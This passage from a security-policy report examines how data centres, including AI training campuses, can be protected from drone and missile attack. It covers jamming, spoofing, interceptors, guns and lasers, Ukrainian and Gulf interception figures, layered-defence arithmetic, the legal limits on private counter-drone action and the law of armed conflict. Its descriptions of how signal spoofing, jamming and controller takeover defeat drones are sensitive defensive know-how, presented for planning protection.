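| High-power microwaves | Groups of small drones | Hundreds of metres to 1 or 2 km | Electricity |
| Laser | A few drones in clear weather | One to several kilometres | Electricity |
| Missile | Large or fast drones | A few kilometres to over 100 km | About $1 million (NASAMS) to over $3 million (Patriot) |

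### Jamming, false navigation signals and takeover

A jammer transmits radio noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands. It works if the noise is strong enough at the drone to drown out those commands. Both signals weaken with the square of the distance, so with similar aerials, a jammer with 100 times the pilot's power can match the pilot's signal from ten times as far away. A drone is therefore easiest to jam when it is close to the jammer and far from its pilot.

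When jamming cuts a drone's radio link, the drone may hover, land, return to its take-off point or keep going, depending on settings the defender can't control. Jamming does nothing to a drone that needs no radio commands, such as a one-way attack drone on a programmed route. Jamming can also cut off the guards' radios, the site's wireless sensors and the neighbours' Wi-Fi, because many drones use the same frequencies as Wi-Fi.

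False navigation signals imitate those of GPS or similar satellites, so the drone miscalculates its position and flies off course. They can work on a one-way attack drone that has no link to a pilot, but they work less well if the drone also navigates with cameras or motion sensors. The diverted drone could still come down on neighbouring property.

This method is hazardous well beyond the site, because aircraft, ships and phones rely on the same satellites. Many data centres also set their clocks by these satellites, and a wrong clock can disrupt databases and make security logs useless. An operator near a transmitter used for this purpose, including a military one, needs a second source of time, such as an on-site atomic clock.

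Takeover equipment imitates the pilot's controller and orders the drone to land at a chosen spot. It disturbs other radio users least and leaves the police with an intact drone to examine. But the supplier must first have studied the radio link of that drone model, so the equipment is unlikely to work on home-built or military drones. The drone maker can also block the takeover with a software update. Buyers need to know which models the equipment covers and how quickly the supplier adds new ones.

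### Nets, interceptor drones and guns

A net tangles a drone's propellers. Guards can fire a net from the ground, or a defending drone can carry one further out and sometimes lower the captured drone gently. Nets are suited to stopping small drones over crowded places. They are no use against a 200 kg drone flying at 50 metres per second, and a hand-held launcher covers only a small part of a large campus.

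An interceptor drone rams its target or explodes beside it. In February 2026, a Ukrainian Air Force colonel said interceptors accounted for about 30% of the drones that Ukraine destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). Ukraine's commander-in-chief said they accounted for more than 70% of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv that month. President Zelenskyy put their average success rate at 68%, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills*, but it is unclear whether he was counting every launch or only those in which the interceptor reached its target.

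Interceptor drones are only slightly faster than many of their targets, so they have less margin for error than missiles. Welsch (2026), an analyst who tracks Russian air attacks, explains in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI* that even a small error in predicting the target's path can cause a miss.

Suppose an interceptor with a top speed of 300 km/h (83 metres per second) waits beside the hall, and radar detects a drone 3 km away, approaching at 50 metres per second. If identification and the decision to launch take 35 seconds, the drone will be 1,250 m away when the interceptor launches. Ignoring the time the interceptor needs to take off and climb, the two meet head-on about 780 m from the hall. If the interceptor misses, it has about 16 seconds to turn round and catch up before the drone reaches the hall.

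Jet-powered drones leave even less time because they fly at around 400 km/h (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September*, 2026). One would cover the 3 km in 27 seconds and hit the hall before the interceptor launches. Earlier detection would allow one head-on attempt, but the interceptor is too slow to catch a drone that gets past it.

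Guns are simple and work on drones that jamming can't stop. Automated turrets aim faster than a person can, and Ukraine has put more than 12 Sky Sentinel turrets around Kyiv. Ukraine's defence ministry reported that turrets had shot down dozens of drones over the city in a month (Vivdych, 2026, *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*). The ministry also credited turrets in a private project with more than 60 targets. That figure is doubtful, because the ministry had given the same number two weeks earlier for all private air-defence teams.

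A machine gun with a range of 1 km has 20 seconds to hit a drone approaching at 50 metres per second, and nine seconds to hit a jet-powered one. A campus would need several guns to cover every side. Bullets from a heavy machine gun can travel more than 6 km if they miss, which rules out firing in many directions near a town.

### Microwaves, lasers and missiles

A high-power microwave weapon fires a burst of radio energy that drives currents through a drone's wiring and disrupts or burns out its electronics. It can disable drones that have no radio link, and its beam is wide enough to hit several at once. The beam's intensity falls with the square of the distance, which limits its range. The effect depends on the drone's wiring and shielding, so success against one model is weak evidence that the weapon will work against another.

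This weapon is awkward to use near a data centre because pump controllers, cameras, door readers and fire alarms all contain electronics it could disrupt, and many of them are outdoors. A metal-clad hall gives the racks some protection, but cables can carry a surge inside. The buyer should have the supplier prevent the weapon from firing towards the site's equipment or aircraft routes, then test it at low power before relying on it.

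A laser heats one spot on a drone until something burns or breaks. It has to stay on that spot for several seconds, so it can deal with only one drone at a time. A laser that reaches 2 km, needs six seconds for each drone and takes two seconds to move to the next could stop five drones approaching together at 180 km/h, but only two at 400 km/h. Fog, rain, smoke and dust weaken the beam, and a stray beam can injure a pilot's eyes.

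Missiles work at longer range and can catch fast drones, but normally only armed forces have them. Armed forces can also use fighter aircraft. The Ukrainian Air Force says its Mirage jets hit 98% of the drones and cruise missiles they engage, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's air defenses world class and improving*. Nobody outside the Air Force appears to have checked that figure.

Success against drones is weak evidence that a defence can stop ballistic missiles. Of the ballistic missiles Russia fired between September and November 2026, Ukraine stopped just 8%, as The New Voice of Ukraine (2026) reported in *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*.

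### Interception rates in Ukraine and the Gulf

According to Ukraine's defence ministry, the country's interception rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 89.9% in March 2026 (Euromaidan Press, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, 2026).

Later figures come from Welsch's database, which uses the Ukrainian Air Force's reports, checked against other public sources. He estimates the error in its interception rates at under 5%. In *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*, Welsch (2026) found that Ukraine stopped 90.1% of the 5,744 long-range drones launched at cities and civilian targets in June. The other 571 got through, and drones hit 485 objects. The interception rate was 93% to 96% in large raids on Kyiv, and lower when Russia sent fewer drones at scattered targets. An AI campus far from any city might resemble the scattered targets more than Kyiv.

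These rates are a poor guide to the safety of one building for two reasons. First, Ukraine reports drones "shot down or suppressed" as a single figure, as in Ukrinform's *Air defense forces intercept 106 out of 136 Russian drones*. A jammed drone that misses its target therefore counts as a success, whatever it lands on. Second, the total includes decoys, which made up about 35% of the long-range drones in April 2026, according to Welsch.

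Some published figures don't include an interception rate. Ukraine's Air Force reported destroying 4,657 Shaheds in September, 1,935 of them jet-powered. But UNITED24 Media's *How Effective Is Ukraine's Air Defense?* points out that the Air Force didn't say how many Russia launched.

A good interception rate can fall quickly. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of all drones that Ukraine intercepted fell (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, *A war of drones*, 2026). At the end of September, Ukraine's Air Force announced that it had shot down or jammed a record 84% of jet-powered drones (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, 2026). Two months later, the General Staff reported that 77% had been shot down in one week, compared with 91% of other drones (Vivdych, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's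 jet Shaheds in a week*, 2026).

That week, Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jet-powered drones and to neutralise about 70 others. Judging by the percentages, jets made up roughly three-fifths of the drones launched but almost four-fifths of those that got past the defences. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that on 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the shoot-down rate for jets at 80% and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation".

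In the Gulf, the UAE's defence ministry reported even better results. By 9 March 2026, it had intercepted 1,359 of 1,440 Iranian drones, or 94%, according to Arab Times' *UAE Neutralizes 12 Missiles, 17 Drones in Latest Iranian Attack* (2026). The other 81 came down inside the country. The ministry's later totals are harder to use. By 31 March, it said it had "engaged" 1,977 drones, according to the defence publisher Janes (2026), but that figure may include drones that were not stopped.

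The figures come from a government at war that wanted to reassure residents and investors. Elrom Center (2026), a research centre at Tel Aviv University, also warns that wartime conditions limited access to complete data. Janes notes that the ministry's first report on ballistic missiles in effect put its success rate at an unprecedented 100%, if the five missiles that fell into the sea needed no interception.

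Even if the UAE's drone figures are correct, its defences did not stop drones from hitting Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 1 March, the second day of the attack, the UAE ministry said it had destroyed 311 drones and that 21 had struck civilian targets, an interception rate of 94% (Times of Oman, *UAE air defence intercepts 152 ballistic missiles, over 500 drones*, 2026). The 21 may not include the drones that hit AWS, because the statement covers the morning and AWS says it was first struck in the afternoon.

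For one site, the number of drones aimed at it matters as much as the interception rate. If ten drones head for a hall and each has the same independent chance of getting through, a 94% interception rate leaves a 46% chance that at least one arrives. That chance rises to 65% at a 90% interception rate, and to 93% at the 77% rate reported for jets.

### What it costs to stop a cheap drone

A Shahed drone costs as little as $35,000 to make, according to an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. C4ISRNET calculates that a defender who fires a Patriot missile at it, at over $3 million, spends about 85 times as much as the attacker. UNITED24 Media says a Shahed can cost upwards of $100,000, but even at that price the defender would spend about 30 times as much.

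Interceptor drones reverse the cost imbalance between attacker and defender. If each interceptor costs $5,000 and succeeds 60% of the time, the defender uses an average of 1.67 interceptors, or about $8,300, for each drone it stops. One Ukrainian model, the P1-Sun, costs about $3,000 and shot down more than 3,000 Shaheds between the start of 2026 and late April, according to *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). These prices exclude radars and crews, which could cost a single site far more than the interceptors.

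The ratio helps show which side can afford to keep going, but it is a bad way to decide whether to fire at a particular drone because it leaves out what the drone would destroy. In the earlier example, one drone stopped half of a 100-megawatt site for six months and caused a $1 billion loss. A $3 million missile is worth its price if it cuts the chance of that loss by more than 0.3 percentage points. If the drone had a 50% chance of hitting and the missile would stop it nine times out of ten, firing would prevent $450 million in losses on average.

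But a missile fired at a drone cannot be used later against a ballistic missile, which an interceptor drone cannot stop. Ukraine intercepted none of the ballistic missiles in an attack on 6 July, which Welsch sees as a sign of a critical shortage of interceptor missiles. When a commander has few missiles left, firing one at a drone could allow later damage worth much more than the missile's $3 million price. Cheap interceptors are therefore useful even near a site valuable enough to justify firing a missile, because they save missiles for attacks that only missiles can stop.

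### Ten drones against two layers

Defenders combine methods in layers so that one can stop drones that another misses. Suppose ten drones attack a site with two layers, each of which stops 80% of the drones that reach it. If the layers are independent, each drone has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of getting through both, so on average 0.4 drones get through. The chance that all ten are stopped is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 34%.

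Layers are seldom independent, often because they use the same radar. Suppose two layers each stop 80% of drones. If they failed independently, 4% of drones would get past both. Now suppose both layers rely on a radar that misses 10% of drones, and neither can stop a drone the radar has missed. Each layer still stops 80% of all drones, because it stops 89% of those the radar detects. But even if their other failures are independent, 11% of drones get past both.

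The average number of drones getting through is the same if the radar detects every drone in nine attacks out of ten and none in the tenth. At least one drone then gets through in only 21% of attacks, but all ten get through in one attack in ten. An attack in which all ten get through may be no worse than losing one hall for an operator with a backup site that can take over, but it could be ruinous for an operator with everything on one campus.

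| Two layers against ten drones | Average number getting through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.4 | 34% |
| Shared radar that misses one drone in ten | 1.1 | 69% |
| Shared radar that fails in one attack in ten | 1.1 | 21% |
| First layer has only four interceptors | 1.4 | 78% |

In the last row, the first layer runs out of ammunition after firing four interceptors, each with an 80% chance of stopping a drone. The other six drones face only the second layer. An attacker can also use cheap decoys to exhaust the interceptors, so the buyer should ask how many drones the system can engage before someone has to reload it.

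Layers can also share a communications link. In October 2026, disruptions to the satellite internet service Starlink threatened Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). A faster drone can weaken two layers at once, since it outruns interceptors and gives guns less time. One layer can also interfere with another, as when a jammer cuts the control link to the site's own interceptors, so the operator has to test the layers together.

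A second radar on a separate power supply may protect a site more than a third way of shooting drones down. In the second row of the table, adding an independent radar that also misses one drone in ten would cut the share of drones that go undetected from 10% to 1%, and the average number getting through from 1.1 to about 0.2.

### Falling debris

A drone still has weight, speed and perhaps a live warhead after a defender hits it. On 28 February 2026, missile debris fell on a residential area in the UAE and killed a civilian, according to the state news agency WAM (2026). The newspaper Aletihad (2026) reports that interception debris also caused minor damage to civilian facilities. Debris hit Oracle's building in Dubai in April.

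The wreck keeps moving forward as it falls. From a height of 300 m, the fall takes about eight seconds, ignoring air resistance. A drone flying at 50 metres per second travels about 390 m in that time, and a jet-powered one about 870 m. If the interceptor in the earlier example hits the slower drone 780 m from the hall, the wreck lands well short of it. A jet-powered drone hit at the same place could land on the far side of the hall. Air resistance shortens these distances, but parts of a broken drone can scatter in all directions.

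Defenders should therefore try to hit drones over empty land, well before they reach the site. That land may belong to someone else, so the operator should tell neighbours where debris could fall and how to take shelter. Interceptors that miss also need a safe way to come down. The US military's Joint Interagency Task Force 401 has awarded a $5.2 million agreement for the Bumblebee V2, which it describes as a "low-collateral" interceptor, according to the US Army's *JIATF-401 acquires advanced kinetic counter-drone system to enhance warfighter lethality* (2026). A buyer should ask how many metres the debris from such an interceptor could spread and how many kilograms it could weigh.

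Sometimes it is safer to leave the drone alone. A 1 kg camera drone flying over a cooling yard does little immediate harm, but if it is brought down it could damage a fan or injure a technician. After an attack with larger drones, an unexploded warhead can keep repair crews out of the site until bomb-disposal experts have removed it.

### Interceptors offered to data centres

On 4 August 2026, the San Francisco start-up Impact Drones launched a subscription service called Air Defense as a Service. A sealed box of interceptor drones sits at the customer's site. When sensors detect a hostile drone, an interceptor breaks through the lid, navigates with cameras and rams the target. The subscription includes hardware, replacement interceptors and monitoring, according to the company's press release, which EDR Magazine published as *Impact launches Air Defense as a Service* (2026). The company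 also wants to sell to airports, military bases and power companies.

Impact describes two interceptors, Hunter and Sable. Hunter flies at up to 300 km/h, and the company says its hardware is derived from drones used against Shaheds in Ukraine. That is some evidence that the airframe works, but not that the complete system of box, sensors and automatic launch does. Sable is designed to chase jets at 825 km/h, but it was still in development in August, so a site that subscribed then would have had no Impact product able to catch a 400 km/h drone from behind.

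The release includes no test results, price or customer name. According to the release, pilot deployments would begin in the third quarter of 2026. ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026), a Russian trade report from the same week, also describes trial deliveries as planned. The release cites no source for its claim that Amazon lost $200 million in one day.

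Unmanned Airspace reports that the Impact system stops drones physically instead of jamming them. Ramming a drone does not disturb a data centre's radios or clocks, but the wreck and the interceptor both fall, possibly on the site's cooling plant.

In June, DefSecIntel launched a similar system called DroneHive, an automated trailer that carries several interceptors and works with the company's own sensor platform, according to Hill (2026), in *Eurosatory 2026*. Reinvantage's *Cloud cover* (2026) says data-centre operators are already deploying systems that can neutralise drones, but it doesn't name any of these operators. The two operators it mentions, Novva and Compass, use or are testing drones for security patrols.

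Before subscribing, an operator should see the whole system work, from the first sensor alert until the wreck lands, including at night and after the box has been closed for months. One successful demonstration proves little, because an interceptor that hits three targets out of three could still have a true success rate as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to hit 14 in a row before the buyer could be that confident of a rate above 80%, and the result would apply only to drones as fast as those in the test.

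## Who may act against a drone, and who provides air defence

In the United States, a private company is allowed to watch for drones over its data centre but generally not to stop them. Local police gained the power to do so only in 2026, and few officers can use it yet. The armed forces are responsible for defending against attacks with military drones, although some governments have started to give companies a role in air defence.

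### What an American operator may do alone

Radar, ordinary and thermal cameras, and microphones carry the least legal risk. The US Department of Homeland Security's counter-drone rule (DHS, 2026) lists them as equipment that needs no special authority. A radar transmits, so its owner may still need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

The law on radio receivers is less clear. The Wiretap Act restricts intercepting the content of communications, and the Pen/Trap Statute restricts collecting the signalling data that accompanies them. A receiver that decodes the link between a drone and its pilot might break either law. The DHS list omits receivers. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the government to confirm that companies may collect data such as a drone's position and speed (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026, *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security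 and Department of Justice*).

In the Department of Justice's *Charging Policy Concerning Defensive Actions Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), the acting attorney general wrote that the complexity of these laws may often have deterred lawful drone detection. The acting attorney general told federal prosecutors not to charge untrained police, or people working with them, for detecting drones before 1 December 2026, but gave no such assurance to companies acting alone.

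Receiving Remote ID is the safest use of a receiver, because drones broadcast it for others to receive. But as Crenshaw and Roberti point out, hostile pilots are the least likely to broadcast it.

Stopping a drone can break several federal laws. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) and on the DHS rule.

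| Action | Law it may break |
|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | Section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids deliberate interference with authorised radio communications |
| Sending false navigation signals | Section 333 and the law against interfering with satellites |
| Taking over the controls | The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the law against aircraft piracy |
| Shooting, ramming or netting | The law against destroying aircraft |

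American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so the last of these laws protects drones as well as airliners. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. A guard who shot down a drone might plead self-defence, but operators should not rely on that defence when planning protection.

### Federal agents and local police

In 2018, Congress exempted the Justice and Homeland Security departments from some of these laws when they protect certain facilities from drones (6 U.S.C. § 124n). The defence and energy departments have their own powers, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). In November 2026, federal agencies signed an agreement on countering drones without endangering civilians (Vincent, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, 2026).

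The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence authorisation act of December 2025, extended similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. The rule implementing it took effect on 1 July 2026. Officers can earn a detection certificate through a free online course. To stop drones, they need a second certificate from a two-week residential course at the FBI's training centre in Alabama.

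A data centre cannot obtain these certificates for its own guards, because the rule covers officers and employees of public agencies and excludes contractors. A police department therefore cannot make the guards eligible by hiring them as contractors. A guard also cannot press the button under an officer's supervision, because the person who gives the command must hold the certificate.

Before stopping a drone, the officer must reasonably conclude that it poses a credible threat now. Earlier flights over the site count as evidence but are not enough alone. The officer must choose the least disruptive method that would work, and may not act if falling debris or lost communications would endanger the public more than the drone does. The rule lists surveillance as one sign of a threat, but only for sites that the law protects from surveillance. Police may therefore have weak grounds for bringing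 down a drone that is only filming an ordinary data centre.

Police normally need a signed plan for each operation. For critical infrastructure, they can approve a standing plan that lasts up to 365 days. A senior police official decides whether a site qualifies, so it needs no federal designation. An operator that wants such a plan should show that official which hospitals, banks or public services would fail if the site did.

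The shortage of trained officers is a bigger obstacle. By 1 July 2026, the FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. Filling one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for leave and sickness, so 61 officers could cover about 12 posts nationwide. An officer who has to drive to the site will usually arrive too late, since even a slow drone detected 3 km away reaches the hall in two and a half minutes.

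The legal basis for police jamming is also uncertain. The SAFER SKIES Act sets aside a specific list of laws that does not include section 333. On 2 July, FCC staff ruled that police in the programme share the federal government's immunity, and gave them permission to transmit for 180 days. The permission expires at the end of December 2026 unless the FCC renews it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes a challenge from CTIA, the wireless industry's association. CTIA argues that the FCC cannot grant an exemption that Congress left out, and that the police act independently, not as federal agents. CTIA has an interest in winning because its members would suffer the interference, but the omission of section 333 gives its argument some force. Given this uncertainty, a site should not rely on police jamming alone.

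An operator that offers to pay for police equipment should first ask the police which models they may use, because the list of authorised systems is on an FBI portal for law enforcement, according to an FCC order (2026).

### Flight restrictions under section 2209

Section 2209 of a 2016 aviation law required the FAA to let owners of critical sites apply for restrictions on drone flights nearby. The FAA published its proposed rule ten years later, in *Designation—Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026). It extended the comment period to 5 August, and the Chamber of Commerce still described the rule as a proposal in late October. Under the existing rules, a private site needs a government sponsor to get a restriction, according to the law firm Venable (2026).

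A data centre could apply if losing it would have a debilitating effect on national security, critical government operations, or several industries across a region. Internet exchange points with peak traffic of at least 1 terabit per second could also apply. A cloud site that serves banks and hospitals would have a good case, but a campus that only trains AI models might not, because few outside services would stop if training did. Accelerators worth $3 billion would not qualify a site on their own, because the criteria depend on who needs the site.

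The restriction would normally stop at the property line and at 400 feet (122 m) above the ground, and last up to five years. Some commercial drones could still cross the site if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the site and left as quickly as practicable. If the property line is 129 m from a hall, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers that distance in about six seconds. A pilot could also film the site from just outside the property line.

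The restriction would keep law-abiding pilots away, leaving guards with fewer drones to investigate, and would let the authorities punish pilots who violate it. Many pilots would still ignore or overlook it. ASIS International reports that by 20 June, federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around American World Cup venues. The restriction would not give the site any new power to detect or stop a drone.

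A stricter "special" restriction would require each outside operator to get permission from both the FAA and the government agency responsible for the site. To get one, a private site would usually need the backing of a federal security agency, an intelligence agency or the Pentagon, which it might get if it does important military work.

Even a weak restriction may be worth its likely cost. The FAA estimates that if about 9,000 sites obtain restrictions, the total cost, including the government's own, would be $21 million to $31 million a year, or roughly $2,300 to $3,400 a site. Applicants would have to describe their fences and other precautions, and any drone traffic they know of from the previous 24 months, so an operator that may apply would benefit from logging flights now.

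### A designation for data centres

Data centres are not among the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors that the United States recognises, and mostly fall under the information technology sector. Bloomberg Government reported that Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said at a House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on 29 April 2026 that the resilience of data centres deserved as much attention as the debate over building them. Making data centres a separate sector is one way to give their resilience more attention.

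The best argument for giving an agency a clear duty to data centres is that nobody in government fully knows what depends on which data centre. CISA had begun to study how a data-centre failure could spread to sectors such as healthcare, but a government shutdown halted the work. An agency with that duty might finish the study and set minimum security standards.

The case against a new designation is that data centres already count as information technology, and many small ones matter to few people. Designation would also do little against drones, because the police can already treat a data centre as critical infrastructure and the FAA proposal already includes criteria for data centres. Duties, money and trained officers would matter more.

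Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brought them closer government support, but their owners still have no general right to bring down a drone.

### Britain, the European Union and the UAE

Under a 2021 law, British police can order a pilot to land a drone and can search people for evidence of certain drone offences. Deliberate interference with radio communications is a crime, so a data centre cannot run a jammer without official authority. The American position is similar, except that police there depend on a single new training programme.

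The European Union has common rules for flying drones, and its members can create zones that restrict flights. The power to bring a drone down comes mainly from national law, which varies widely between countries. France has gone furthest in allowing private defence. In August 2026, its parliament passed a law that lets approved operators of critical infrastructure and their contractors detect, jam and shoot down drones near designated facilities, according to Defense News' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026). To use these powers, a French data centre would need an approved operator and a designated site.

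Germany has concentrated on its police and armed forces. In October 2025 it moved to let police shoot down drones and to create a counter-drone unit in the federal police, according to Cyprus Mail's *Germany to allow police to shoot down drones* (2025). The government also drafted a reform that would let the armed forces use force against drones inside Germany, according to Clasmann and Schmitt-Roschmann's *Germany backs military role in domestic drone defence*. The German constitution tightly limits what the armed forces may do inside the country in peacetime.

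In the UAE, the armed forces provide air defence, as they did during the Iranian attacks of 2026. The government banned private drone flights in January 2022, after a deadly attack on Abu Dhabi, and began to relax the ban in late 2024. A site operator there should assume that it needs official permission for any equipment that transmits signals or fires at a drone, and should ask before importing it.

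### Who should defend a data centre from military attack

Emily Harding argues in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* that technology companies have neither armies nor air defences, so the government must help them. She wants the United States to treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country. She also proposes faster intelligence sharing, and government insurance if private cover for acts of war is insufficient.

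Her deterrence proposal is the weakest of the three. Iran was already at war with the United States when it struck Amazon, so a threat of American retaliation would have added little deterrence. On 11 March, an outlet linked to the IRGC listed 29 more technology sites as targets. Intelligence sharing would help more directly, because even a day's notice would let an operator move work elsewhere and send staff home.

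Reinvantage argues, against Harding, that companies need their own air defence. A licence from the state, as in France, is a compromise between these positions. US Senator Tom Cotton has proposed one in the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act*. The bill would allow private operators with federal training and certification to act against drones that pose a credible threat to designated facilities, according to CBS News. It names nuclear power stations and key parts of the electricity grid, Commercial UAV News reports, so a data centre would need a designation.

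Speed is the strongest argument for letting the site act. The law firm Woods Rogers warns in *Senate Bill and FAA May Expand Airspace Protection and Counter Drone Options* that police may be unable to deal with a drone in time. In the earlier example, a drone flying at 50 metres per second left 25 seconds after the alarm, too little time even to telephone a police station. But the state could station its own crews at the most important sites. Military radars may also detect long-range drones many minutes before the site does, in which case the armed forces could act sooner.

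The cost of state defence depends on how many sites it covers. At the $6 million per site per year assumed earlier for drone-stopping equipment, protecting all 9,000 sites in the FAA's scenario would cost $54 billion a year, and protecting 40 large campuses would cost $240 million. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, expect much economic activity to depend on a few dozen such campuses and want military planners to prepare to defend them. Taxpayers could fairly ask the owners to contribute, since the owners chose the locations and earn the profits. The owners could reply that an outage also harms banks and hospitals that pay them nothing extra for air defence.

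The risk of accidents is the main reason to limit the number of private defenders. If 9,000 sites each fired at a harmless aircraft once in ten years, there would be 900 such mistakes a year. Better training would reduce that number, and state forces make mistakes too. But a military commander, unlike a guard at one site, can see friendly aircraft across a whole region and order every crew to hold fire. A licence could require a live link to air traffic control and a way for the authorities to switch the weapons off remotely.

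Defense News reports that European companies also worry about who may order a response and who is liable if a falling drone kills someone. In peacetime, a licence can settle much of the uncertainty by naming the person in charge, requiring insurance and making the site keep recordings. War raises a harder problem, because guards who shoot at enemy drones to protect a data centre that has become a lawful target could lose their own legal protection from attack while they do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance treats defending a military objective against enemy forces as taking a direct part in the fighting.

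A licence therefore makes the most sense for small drones at a few vital sites where the police cannot keep trained officers. Against long-range military drones, it is better for the armed forces to control the weapons and for the operator to supply sensor data, land and some of the money.

### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

The main legal test for whether an object is a military objective is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States and Iran have not ratified the treaty, but states widely accept the test as binding custom. The American government interprets "effective contribution" more broadly than most states do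 and includes some economic activity that sustains a war.

A hall that runs software an air force uses to choose targets clearly contributes to military action. But if the air force can switch to a copy in another country within minutes, destroying the hall may bring no definite advantage. Good backups can weaken the legal case for an attack, but only if the attacker knows about them.

A strike in Tehran on 11 March 2026 is a harder case. According to CSIS, it hit a data centre linked to Bank Sepah that held salary data for the Iranian army and the IRGC, and disrupted their pay. An army needs to pay its soldiers, but payroll supports the fighting much less directly than targeting software does, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the data centre met the first condition.

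The word "purpose" in the treaty covers future use, which matters for sites that train AI models. If a company is training a model for an army's weapons, the site could become a target before the army uses the model. A general model that an army might buy one day is a much weaker reason to treat the site as a target.

Even when both conditions hold, the attacker must take feasible precautions and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Staff deaths and injuries count as harm, and many lawyers would also count foreseeable deaths in a hospital that loses its computers. Inconvenience and lost income generally do not count.

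All these judgements are harder when military and civilian computing share a hall. If an attacker cannot strike one without the other, the whole hall may become a military objective, although the civilian harm must still be weighed against the military advantage. Cloud software can also move work between buildings within minutes, so an attacker may be relying on old information, and a civilian customer may not know that an army is using the next rack.

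The test applies to each object separately. The Modern War Institute reports that Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets, but such a declaration cannot make all their buildings lawful targets. Reinvantage makes a similar mistake when it concludes that data centres are now military targets because the Pentagon uses commercial clouds. Some data centres may be, depending on what they run.

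An operator with a military customer can reduce the danger to others by keeping the military work in a separate building, well away from civilian halls, and by recording where it runs. The operator still cannot rely on the law to prevent a missile strike. Harding doubts that Iran or Russia would respect the distinction between companies and combatants.

### From first alarm to police or military action

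The sequence below is for an American site with no police or soldiers stationed there. The last column marks the decisions the operator may not make alone.

| Step | What happens | May the operator decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the alarm | Guards confirm the target by camera and look for Remote ID and the site's own drones | Yes, with equipment that its lawyers have approved |
| Protect people | Staff take cover; guards hold deliveries and close the loading dock | Yes |
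| Call for help | Guards call the police; in a war, they also call the air-defence contact | Yes |
| Look for the pilot | Guards search the site and may ask the pilot to land | Yes on its own land, after asking the police whether to approach |
| Judge the threat | A certified officer decides whether this drone poses a credible threat | No: the police or a federal agency decides |
| Stop the drone | A certified officer jams it, takes it over or brings it down under an approved plan, and the police tell the FAA within five minutes of switching on the system | No: the police or a federal agency decides |
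| Use military weapons | A commander decides whether to fire, and with what | No: the armed forces decide |
| Deal with the wreck | Police or bomb-disposal experts make it safe and keep it as evidence | No: the authorities decide when staff may approach |
| Restart work | Managers inspect the equipment and bring staff back | Only after the authorities release the area |
| Report | Police report any action to stop the drone within 48 hours; the operator gives them its recordings | The operator keeps its own log; the police make the official report |

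Guards should start protecting people and calling for help while they are still checking a drone alert. One person can watch the camera while a second sounds the alarm and a third telephones the police. A guard on duty alone should sound the alarm first, because a drone flying at 50 metres per second may arrive before anyone answers the telephone.

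## Limiting the damage when a drone or missile gets through

Even good air defences let some drones through. The damage then depends on what covers the equipment, how far a fire can spread and how many racks share a pump or a transformer. Measures that limit this damage are called passive protection because they work without anyone detecting the drone or shooting at it.

### Ukraine's sheltered transformers

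The best evidence on passive protection comes from Ukraine's electricity grid, which Russia has attacked heavily since October 2022. In 2023, Ukraine's government set three levels of protection for large substations. The table draws on *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the news outlet Business Censor, with prices converted at 42 hryvnias to the dollar.

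| Level | Construction | Meant to stop | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with rock or sand) | Fragments | Lowest of the three |
| II | Reinforced-concrete shelter around a transformer | One-way attack drones and missile fragments | $3 million to $12 million a transformer |
| III | Much larger permanent structure | A direct hit by a single missile | About $106 million a substation |

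The range for Level II is wide because prices depended on the buyer. Ukrenergo, the state company that runs the transmission grid, paid about $3 million per transformer, while the government's Restoration Agency paid $5 million to $12 million. A parliamentary commission judged the agency's prices three to four times too high.

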